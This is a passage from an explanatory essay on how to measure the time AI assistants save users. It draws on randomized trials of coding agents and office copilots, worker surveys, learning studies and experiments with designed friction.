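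A results page that answers the question directly may cut the search to a few seconds, but no event marks when the user got the answer. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* that most measures of search satisfaction relied on clicks and time spent on pages, and so failed for users who found their answer without clicking. Their own model, which also used touch gestures on the phone's screen, identified good abandonment with 75% accuracy.

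Over 70% of the exchanges in Yu and colleagues' experiment were a single request and answer. Outside an experiment, a user who closes the app after one answer may have found what they wanted or lost patience. A company could ask a small random sample of users whether they got what they needed, preferably a day later, when the traveller, for example, would have known about her bag.

### What logs leave out

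Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with its help and would have taken without it. The estimates leave out the time people spend outside the chat, as Anthropic acknowledged, so they make the assistant look faster. That time can include checking the answer, finishing the work or continuing it in a later session.

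The time recorded in a log is also hard to interpret. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that gaps between requests made up 92.3% of the time that sessions were open. It labels these gaps "human thinking", but some sessions stayed open for days, so the gaps presumably include time when users were away. When the analysis capped each gap at an hour, the share fell to 64.3%. A different cap would give a different share, and nothing in the log determines which cap is right.

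METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a different rule on 5,305 sessions by seven of its staff. It divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted a window as active if the person typed at least one message, counting it only once if they were working in several sessions. This is reasonable for a programmer who types every few minutes all afternoon, but it would greatly overcount the time the traveller spent on her first errand. She sent messages at 2:02, 2:18, 2:26 and 2:34, so with windows starting on the hour, her 11 active minutes would become 40. The rule would undercount the time of someone who spends half an hour reading code without typing.

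### Failed tasks and unequal tasks

Unfinished tasks have no completion time, but leaving them out of the average can make a worse assistant look faster. Suppose two assistants each get ten errands, five easy and five hard. The first completes each easy errand in 10 minutes and each hard one in 40, for an average of 25. The second completes the easy ones just as fast but fails at each hard one after 15 minutes, and the user then spends 60 minutes doing it by hand. Leaving out the failures gives the second assistant an average of 10 minutes, so it looks more than twice as fast as the first. Including the wasted time and the work by hand raises its average to 42.5 minutes.

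This problem arose in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small trial with robotics engineers. On one task with a 60-minute limit, the two developers working without AI finished after 38 and 42 minutes, while both developers using the agent ran out of time. Leaving them out would leave no completion time to report for the agent on this task, and entering 60 minutes would understate the time they needed by an unknown amount. A safer measure is the share of tasks people had completed correctly after 10 minutes, 20 minutes and so on. For the weaker assistant in the example, that share reaches half after 10 minutes and stays there.

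Dropping some data can be reasonable. Yu and colleagues excluded wrong and careless answers so that people who rushed wouldn't lower the average times. This removed only 6.3% of the answers from people working alone and 4.0% from those with AI, so it can't have changed the times much. The same exclusion would be a serious problem in a study where one group failed a third of its tasks.

METR included failed tasks in its analysis, counting the user's time on them but crediting the agent with no time saved. But the language model used to judge success classified users who moved on without complaint as satisfied, and it evaluated each session separately. If the traveller had discovered the missing bag the next day and started a new chat, her first session would have counted as a success.

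Tasks also differ in size, so the choice of average matters. Suppose an assistant turns a 4-minute errand into an 8-minute one and cuts a 100-minute job to 50 minutes. The total falls from 104 minutes to 58, a saving of 44%. But averaging the ratios for each task (2 and 0.5) gives 1.25, or 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios, which many studies use, is exactly 1, or no change. Lijo recommends comparing totals, because that is what a manager means by hours saved. A user who mostly has 4-minute errands might reasonably object, because long tasks dominate the total.

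As assistants improve, people also bring them harder work, so the average time per task can rise even though every task has become faster. Comparing each task with its own baseline avoids this, but some tasks have no real baseline. The engineers in the case study said they used agents for much work they would otherwise have put off. In METR's study, one staff member reviewed eight pieces of finished code and judged that 3.5 of them would never have existed without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. That work may well be valuable, but it saved no time, because nobody would have done it by hand.

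### Waiting for an agent

Active time leaves out waiting on the assumption that people can use that time for something else. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and found that this depends on what the developers do while the agent runs. Sometimes they monitor it, reading its output for mistakes. At other times they wait, which leaves them free to plan another task or watch YouTube. They often switch between monitoring and waiting during a single run. In a survey of developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one respondent described working on two or three problems at once while the AI responded, and another gave the agent a task before going to a meeting.

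On her second errand, the traveller saves 15 active minutes if she works during the 10 minutes of waiting, and 5 if she watches the chat instead. If she switches back and forth, she saves somewhere in between, minus the time it takes her to get back into her work after each switch.

Short waits are especially hard to use. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and most said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, although it felt like wasted time. Eleven also reported switching to other work. Seven reported turning to their phones or social media, and some of them found it hard to return. Participants could seldom predict how long a wait would last. The researchers tried to predict it with a model, but gave up because the predictions weren't accurate enough.

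They then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without being asked and suggests ideas to explore, and the user can ask questions without interrupting the agent. Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, and each participant did one task with Sidecar and one without. The median of the 119 waits was about 75 seconds. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar, compared with 13% with it. With Sidecar, they also felt that their attention drifted less and that they made more progress while the agent worked.

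But participants found the work more mentally demanding, with the median rating rising from 2.5 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Reported effort rose from 3 to 4.5, though this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having asked eleven questions. Some participants found that new suggestions arrived before they had dealt with the last ones. Participants were using an unfamiliar tool on assigned tasks of about 15 minutes, and five mentioned its novelty, so the effort might well decline with practice.

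Sidecar turned waiting time into active time, so it made the tasks worse if active time is the only measure. But participants felt more involved, and several noticed unwanted decisions early enough to step in. Stepping in early might have saved more repair time than Sidecar added in active time, but Pu and colleagues collected surveys, logs and interviews and did not grade the finished work, so nobody knows whether it did.

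AI can also reduce effort without saving time. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people took about as long with AI as without it, but rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a 7-point scale. A user might welcome that reduction, but neither elapsed nor active time would reflect it.

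## Whether users end up with more time

The traveller's first errand saved her 14 minutes of active time if she would have needed 25 minutes on the airline's website. The 25 minutes is an estimate, because she didn't book the flight that way. Every claim about time saved needs a baseline like this, and a bad baseline can distort the result more than a badly timed task.

### Where a baseline comes from

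The most reliable method is to randomly assign who uses the assistant, or which tasks they use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should differ only in whether the assistant is used, so the group without it serves as the baseline. The result is an average for the people, tasks and models in the trial, so it doesn't show how much time any one user saved. The models are also usually out of date by the time the researchers publish.

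It is much easier to ask users how much time they saved. They know things that logs don't record, such as whether they had to redo the work afterwards, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without the assistant. British public bodies that tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's email and office programs, got very different answers from their staff. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* criticises the National Health Service's figure of 43 minutes a day, which came from staff estimates and had no published method. Microsoft reports a saving of 26 minutes a day for a trial across government. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, puts the saving at the Department for Work and Pensions at 19 minutes a day.

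The tax authority, HMRC, corrected its estimate for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. The corrected saving was about 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The jobs also differed, so the correction may not explain the whole range. HMRC assigned its 3,000 licences at random, but the 12 minutes is still not an experimental result, because it comes from users' own estimates rather than from measuring the same thing in people with and without licences.

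A language model can also estimate baselines from transcripts, as in METR's analysis of its own staff. Their work with Claude Code appeared to go between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as it would have without AI. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and mostly higher, which is too coarse to distinguish a modest saving from a loss. If a job took an hour with AI and would have taken 50 minutes without it, an estimate of 100 minutes would make a 10-minute loss look like a 40-minute saving. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four more gets only 2.5 times as much done that day. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit.

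The easiest method is to multiply the number of actions by the minutes each is assumed to save. If a vendor assumes that every email summary saves 6 minutes, then 1,000 summaries count as 100 hours saved. This can give a rough projection if the 6 minutes come from a good trial with similar users. But the formula can't produce a loss, even if half the summaries were wrong. It also converts an engagement metric into hours, so a bug that made people request every summary twice would double the reported saving, much as Bing's bug raised the number of queries.

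### Slower with AI while feeling faster

A randomized trial by METR shows how far off users' own estimates can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any corrections they made after another programmer reviewed the code.

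For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results come to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown may have been very small. But the programmers' belief that they had saved 20 minutes is far outside that interval.

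The programmers reported the time for each task themselves, and those reports show a slowdown. Presumably they noticed roughly how long each task took and mainly misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. If so, timing the assistant more accurately wouldn't have corrected their impression.

The result doesn't apply to programming in general. These people knew their code extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. A year earlier, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a set task and found them about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide confidence interval. Both results may well be right, because doing an assigned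 task is different from working on a project one has known for years.

One of the 16 participants in METR's trial commented on the result in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The participant raised doubts about how tasks had entered the trial, but found it quite plausible that AI had slowed people down on those tasks while they felt faster. The participant agreed, when asked, that this should make them less confident in their current feeling of being faster.

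### The second trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, including coding agents. It covered 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

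METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users never joined. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

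Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the saving. Suppose a programmer has eight ordinary tasks, which take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that AI cuts from 20 hours each to 2. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 40. If the programmer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving in the trial is 10% instead of 50%.

This assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up most, but in the first trial they expected AI to speed them up, and on average it slowed them down. A strong preference for working with AI is therefore weak evidence of time saved, since people may also prefer it because it is less tiring. But after talking to the participants, METR's staff concluded that AI was probably speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before. This makes the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to today's tools, though the second trial doesn't show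 how large the saving has become.

The trial also had trouble measuring time. Some participants ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the measured average time without AI was too short.

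METR is considering several changes, each with drawbacks. It could assign each programmer to work either always with AI or never, rather than assigning task by task. This would remove much of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part. Using set tasks would also stop people from holding tasks back, but would make the study less realistic. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

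### Which tasks to compare

A measure of time saved depends on which tasks it includes, even if it estimates perfectly how long each task would have taken without AI. When AI makes some work easier, people do more of it. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the effect on old tasks, which a person would do without AI, from the effect on new tasks, which the person chooses once AI is available.

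Suppose a software engineer spends half of an 8-hour day writing documents and half on pull requests (proposed code changes). A pull request takes 5 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI, while a document takes an hour either way. If the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each.

The old work would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer does it 1.67 times as fast. But the new work would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours by hand, which makes the engineer look 3 times as fast. METR's example defines the value of a day's work as √(documents × pull requests), which rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a factor of 2.24. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the speedups on the old and new work. The first trial gives some reason to doubt one of those assumptions, that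 people know how much AI helps with each task.

An engineer who answers a survey honestly might therefore say that today's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a saving of 16 hours in an 8-hour day. The gain on old tasks is the most relevant to whether the engineer ends up with more time. With that gain, the engineer could do the old job and stop 3.2 hours early.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Epoch AI, a research group that used language models to judge the work of engineers with Codex, calls its result an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. METR makes a similar argument about Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations, which implies a productivity gain of roughly 17% across the economy. Anthropic estimated an 80% reduction in time for tasks in the conversations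 and assumed that it held for the whole category of work. Claude may well translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person, but it may not speed up the rest of a translator's work as much.

People seem to distinguish speed from value when asked about both. In a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR followed up on these seven and could inspect the work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded,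 so the answers may not be typical even of technical workers.

Past output can also serve as a baseline. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa's models give a much smaller increase in output, though still more than a doubling. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if output has doubled, staff may be working the same hours as before, or longer ones.

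### Email, meetings and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how office workers spent their time without relying on surveys or imagined baselines. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 companies gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months. Microsoft's software logged the time both groups spent on email, in meetings and in documents. The table shows hours per week.

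| | Average before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

The changes in meetings and Word are too small to distinguish from zero. Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they didn't save time by ignoring their colleagues. They finished co-written documents about 42 hours sooner on average, out of 288, but this is elapsed time, which is a poor measure of how long anyone worked on them.

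Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled their inbox, but not meeting lengths, which needed everyone's agreement. People used Copilot most often in meetings, yet they spent no less time in them. A company that multiplied the number of Copilot actions by an assumed number of minutes saved per action would have credited those meetings with large savings.

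The 3.6-hour figure may be too high because it attributes the whole effect to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. If occasional users also saved time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. The 1.3-hour figure for everyone offered Copilot doesn't depend on that assumption. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports on a 2026 update of the study, which covers the second half of the trial and found a reduction of about 2 hours for everyone who used Copilot and 1.4 for everyone offered it. Microsoft sells Copilot and employed three of the four authors, but random assignment and automatic logs leave much less room for wishful thinking than a survey.

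The savings at Britain's Department for Business and Trade were also small and depended on the task. Copilot helped most with writing, but scheduling and making images took longer with it. Some of the extra time was due to poor output, and some was spent on work that people only did because they had Copilot. The evaluation found no evidence that the saved time had made the department more productive.

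### Where the saved time goes

Few workers who spend an hour less on email seem to go home an hour earlier. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

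The two economists then linked the answers to official employment records and compared how users' and non-users' hours had changed since the release of ChatGPT. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) extended this comparison to the end of 2024 and found no effect on recorded hours, ruling out an average change of more than 2%. It also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or those who reported large gains. This shows that users weren't getting the time back as a shorter working week. The savings they reported may still have been real, since an employee on a fixed contract has the same recorded hours however quickly the work goes.

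When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users what they did with the saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

Suh and Oh (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that workers mostly took the time AI saved them as leisure on the job, meaning breaks and idle time during working hours. They surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025. People who had used AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, although about half reported hardly any change. The time workers saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Those who saved more time also reported a larger increase in job satisfaction, even after accounting for changes in output.

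The share of the working day that Korean users spent on such leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which seems too little to account for all of the 3.8%. The surveys also measured time use differently. Danish respondents reported directly what they did with the time, and some may not have liked to admit to longer breaks. The Korean results are based on people's estimates of their hours and output, which are hard to give accurately. Korean offices may also differ from Danish ones. Neither survey supports the assumption that an hour saved is an hour of extra output, which companies often make when they convert minutes into money.

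ActivTrak sells software that monitors how employees spend their time on computers. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compared 10,584 workers' activity in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management software by 94%, and no category fell. In a separate summary, ActivTrak reports that AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day.

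ActivTrak describes no control group or random assignment, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the increases. A person might start using AI because of a promotion or a busy project, either of which would bring more email anyway. The size of the increases is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. For the average worker in Microsoft's trial, doubling the time spent on email would have added nearly 12 hours a week. Yet the average workday across all of ActivTrak's data became 9 minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%. The people in the before-and-after comparison may have spent little time on email to begin with or differed from other employees in some other way. Microsoft's trial assigned access at random, and email time fell both during and outside working hours. But the trial tested an early version of Copilot and couldn't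 show what happens once a whole company expects people to get more done.

Some evidence suggests that programmers work longer hours after adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company before and after they adopted it. The number of days they were active rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity that fell far outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. According to the study, these figures overstate any change in hours, because it detects work from the timestamps of code and reviews, and people who produce more leave more timestamps. For example, someone who had always worked on Sundays but rarely finished anything then would appear to have started working Sundays once AI helped them finish more.

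All of these people were at work, where an employer can fill the time that AI frees. At home, the traveller can decide what to do with her 14 minutes. But the problem of old and new tasks applies there too. Someone who would have looked at five holiday flats, but has an assistant compare forty, hasn't saved the time it takes to look at forty. If reading the comparison takes longer than looking at five, using the assistant took longer, though it may have found a better flat. People also enjoy some household tasks and don't want to shorten them.

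### Time moved to colleagues

An assistant can save its user time by creating work for someone else. Suppose a manager saves 30 minutes by having an assistant write a report, but the report is long and vague, and each of ten colleagues needs 4 extra minutes to find the point. The company loses 10 minutes overall, yet the manager's estimate, the transcript and the vendor's formula would all show a saving.

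In Denmark, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had given them new work. Among teachers who didn't use chatbots, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of new AI-related work overall. The surveys counted people and kinds of task rather than hours, so this work can't be subtracted from the 2.8% time saving that users reported.

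In software, colleagues normally review a pull request before it becomes part of the product. The developers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* were opening 59% more pull requests per active day by April 2026. Their colleagues have 59% more to review per active day, unless the pull requests become smaller or the reviews less thorough. METR's first trial counted the time programmers spent on corrections after a review, but not the reviewer's time. The true slowdown was more than 19% if AI made the code harder to review, and less if it made the code easier to review.

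Random assignment doesn't solve this problem and can even hide it. In Microsoft's trial, workers with and without Copilot belonged to the same companies and wrote to each other. If Copilot had made emails longer, the workers without it would have spent more time reading them, and the wider gap between the two groups would have looked like time saved by Copilot. The effect was probably small here, because for at least half of the workers, no more than about 12% of their close colleagues had Copilot. It would matter more in a company where half of the staff had an assistant. A trial could avoid most of this bias by choosing teams that seldom work together, giving the assistant to some whole teams and not others, and comparing the hours of everyone in them, including those who never open it.

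## Tasks in which less time is the wrong aim

A simple way to test whether users benefit from the time a task takes is to imagine that the finished product arrives at once, and ask what they would have missed. A traveller rebooking a flight wants only the ticket, so she would lose nothing if a correct booking appeared instantly. But someone who asks for help with a French exercise and instantly gets it back filled in hasn't learned the French.

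A learner would still be glad to have the skill sooner. People spend time practicing French because nobody knows how to teach it without practice, so a method that teaches as much in half the time is better. Someone who chats with an assistant about a film for enjoyment isn't waiting for an outcome that could arrive sooner. A company can't learn anything from the length of that chat alone. A long chat isn't a failure, but its last half hour may have been the kind of overstay that Kleinberg and colleagues model.

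Decisions and personal writing are harder to classify because people want different kinds of help with them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would stop ChatGPT from directly answering questions such as "Should I break up?" and have it ask questions that help people weigh their options. That suits someone who is undecided, but it may only irritate someone who has thought about it for months and wants a blunt second opinion. Similarly, one person may just need a finished wedding speech by Saturday, while another wants to write it themselves.

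Even when people write to improve their own well-being, doing more of the writing themselves doesn't always help more. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people wrote a thank-you letter or a reflection on what they were grateful for. Some had an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences, and others had one that only asked questions. The suggestions produced larger gains in positive feelings, while the questions better preserved the writers' sense that the text was their own. This shows that a task can have two benefits that call for different assistants. Everyone had some AI help, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than writing alone.

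### An answer tonight and the skill by June

Suppose a student has a problem set due tonight and an exam in June. The problems take her 80 minutes with hints, or 15 if she copies full solutions. If we measure only tonight, copying saves her 65 minutes. But if she then needs 90 minutes in May to learn what she skipped, copying takes 105 minutes in total, 25 more than working with hints. Copying postpones work, as leaving the figures unchecked does in Lijo's example of the analyst. If the student will never need the material again, though, the 65 minutes are a real saving.

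Most of the evidence suggests that students who take the quick route lose something. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. For high school students it fell by 31.3%, and for fifth graders it didn't detectably change.

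An assistant judged on time saved would have scored very well. But on supervised tests, the odds that college students answered a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2% to 44%). On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI. The study times and test results come from separate datasets, and nobody observed the AI use directly, so the records can't link individual students' shortcuts to their mistakes.

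Experiments support the same conclusion. Rismanchian and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam taken without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some with an assistant that gave the solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more readily than those who had not.

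How people use the help seems to matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, notes that the harm in the fraction study and its companion trials was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. People chose what to ask for, so those who wanted hints may simply have been more motivated. The overview also reports that professional programmers who learned a new software library with AI didn't finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards.

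How well people do with an AI's help is also a poor guide to how well they will later do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Their performance with the AI overestimated how well they would do without it.

However, less time doesn't always mean less learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, although they spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written cover letter, and couldn't edit it, did as well as those who used the tool, so studying a good example was apparently enough. A company that rewarded its assistant for keeping learners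 busy would have made this tool worse, so time spent is no better a measure of learning than time saved.

### Making people think first

Designers call an obstacle friction when they add it on purpose, usually to make people think before they act. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a form of friction called Engage-to-Unlock at Google DeepMind. They asked 398 people to write an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, based on four short research summaries. One group had no AI, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text on request. The Engage-to-Unlock group could ask for guidance from the start, but the chatbot would write text for them only once their own draft contained a position and an argument for it. For a fourth group, the chatbot's writing feature unlocked after the same delay as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group,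 regardless of what the fourth group's participants had written.

Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages about the same research, half of which contained a deliberate error. Nobody had AI help with this.

| Group | Minutes writing | Minutes checking | Total minutes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 3.35 |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 | 7.70 |
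| Copied delay | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 | 5.40 |

People in the Engage-to-Unlock group rated the effort of writing at 5.15 out of 7, against 4.47 with the standard chatbot. They made up the extra writing time by checking the passages faster, with about the same accuracy as the others. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking early had given them a better grasp of the material. But the total times match only because the second task used the same sources. Someone who needed only the essay would have spent nearly five minutes more on it than with the standard chatbot.

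It isn't clear what the writers gained from those minutes. The researchers didn't have the essays graded, and the essays were of similar length in all groups. On average, text copied word for word from the chatbot made up 27% of an Engage-to-Unlock essay, compared with 47% of an essay written with the standard chatbot. By that measure, the Engage-to-Unlock essays were more the writers' own, but the writers didn't feel significantly more ownership, control or satisfaction.

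The fourth group should show whether thinking first does more than waiting. Its members reported about as much effort and took about as long to write, but were slower at checking. This is only weak evidence that thinking first does more, because Su and colleagues recruited the group later rather than assigning people to it at random. Also, 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever getting the feature, 14 of them because of a faulty timer.

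In a Microsoft Research experiment, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half of them had to use panels that made them set goals and break the task into parts. They took 27.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for the others, and their briefs scored slightly higher when graded by a language model. Human raters, who graded 107 of the 594 briefs, saw a larger improvement.

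Neither group had the panels for the second brief. Both took just under 11 minutes, but those who had used the panels before gave the AI clearer instructions and still wrote somewhat better briefs. Eleven extra minutes is a long time to spend on one slightly better brief, but it could be worthwhile if the habit of giving clearer instructions lasts for the next fifty briefs. The experiment covered only a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

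### Six obstacles

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared several kinds of friction directly. Each of 24 people wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with a chatbot that had an obstacle built in. The obstacles were:

- a minimum of 20 words per prompt, with replies about half as long as the prompt
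- having to draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's
- having to hold down four keys at once to read the reply
- replies that disappeared after 15 seconds until the user unlocked them again
- replies of one sentence
- replies that contained only questions

All six obstacles increased effort, frustration and writing time. They also made people feel that the text was more their own, even when the obstacle was just holding down keys. Five of the six improved people's memory of what they had written, and the chatbot that only asked questions improved it most.

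Participants disagreed on whether the effort was worth it. One said the longer prompts forced them to think and led to better answers, while another objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". The questions helped some people find something to say but frustrated a participant who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts. One person got past the word minimum by typing strings of single letters. When asked to design their own chatbot, many participants wanted to turn friction on and off depending on the task.

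Writing the answer alone took less time on average than writing it with any of the six obstacles, and people felt more ownership of the answer and remembered it better. For someone who wanted those benefits from so short a text, using no chatbot was the best option. Longer or harder tasks might well turn out differently.

### When friction becomes an excuse

A company that wants to hold people's attention could describe almost any delay as valuable friction. Engage-to-Unlock more than doubled the number of prompts compared with the standard chatbot, and one-sentence replies nearly tripled the number of turns, from 2.13 to 6.04. Both would look like successes if measured by message count. OpenAI's stated aim of helping people use their attention "well" is reasonable, but without a measure of "well", it could justify a longer session as easily as a shorter one.

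People can also spend more time on a task while being less involved in it. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two articles and then write an essay with AI suggestions. When the suggestions drew only on passages the reader had highlighted, people read for 570 seconds instead of 393 and made three times as many highlights. But they were mostly collecting material for the AI. Unrevised AI text made up 92% of their essays, compared with 71% in the other group, and they felt less ownership of them.

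One test for such claims is whether the user chose the friction. ChatGPT's study mode, which takes people through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer, passes if they turn it on themselves. The student could turn it on in February, when June seems important, and keep a way to turn it off in an emergency. The researchers imposed the friction in the experiments above, so the results show what it does to people but not who would want it.

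Another test is whether users would later choose the same help again. The timing of the question matters, because effort is unpleasant while it lasts. Kewenig and colleagues' participants rated the AI as less helpful when it made them plan, although they wrote better briefs. The student's opinion would be more informative after her exam result than halfway through the problem set. But people can also judge too favourably. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had practised a game with AI help later rated their success without it higher than people who had never had help did, but they didn't play significantly better.

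A company should therefore also measure whether the promised benefit appears. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested different styles of AI advice for people who were judging information. A style that raised questions and alternatives without any grounding took longer and caused more frustration, without significantly improving accuracy. The company has to name the benefit beforehand, since with enough measures one of them will probably improve. Even holding down four keys can give users a feeling of ownership, for example, but Engage-to-Unlock has not yet been tested for whether it improves their writing.

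In learning tasks, where users can be tested later, an assistant should add friction only if the user consents and tests show that it helps them learn. An enjoyable conversation or a hard personal decision may have no result to measure, so the best evidence is the user's later judgement.

### Asking what the time is for

A company can't score time sensibly until it knows what the user wanted from the task.

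| What the user wants | What to score |
|---|---|
| A result, such as a new ticket | Time until the result is correct, against the baseline |
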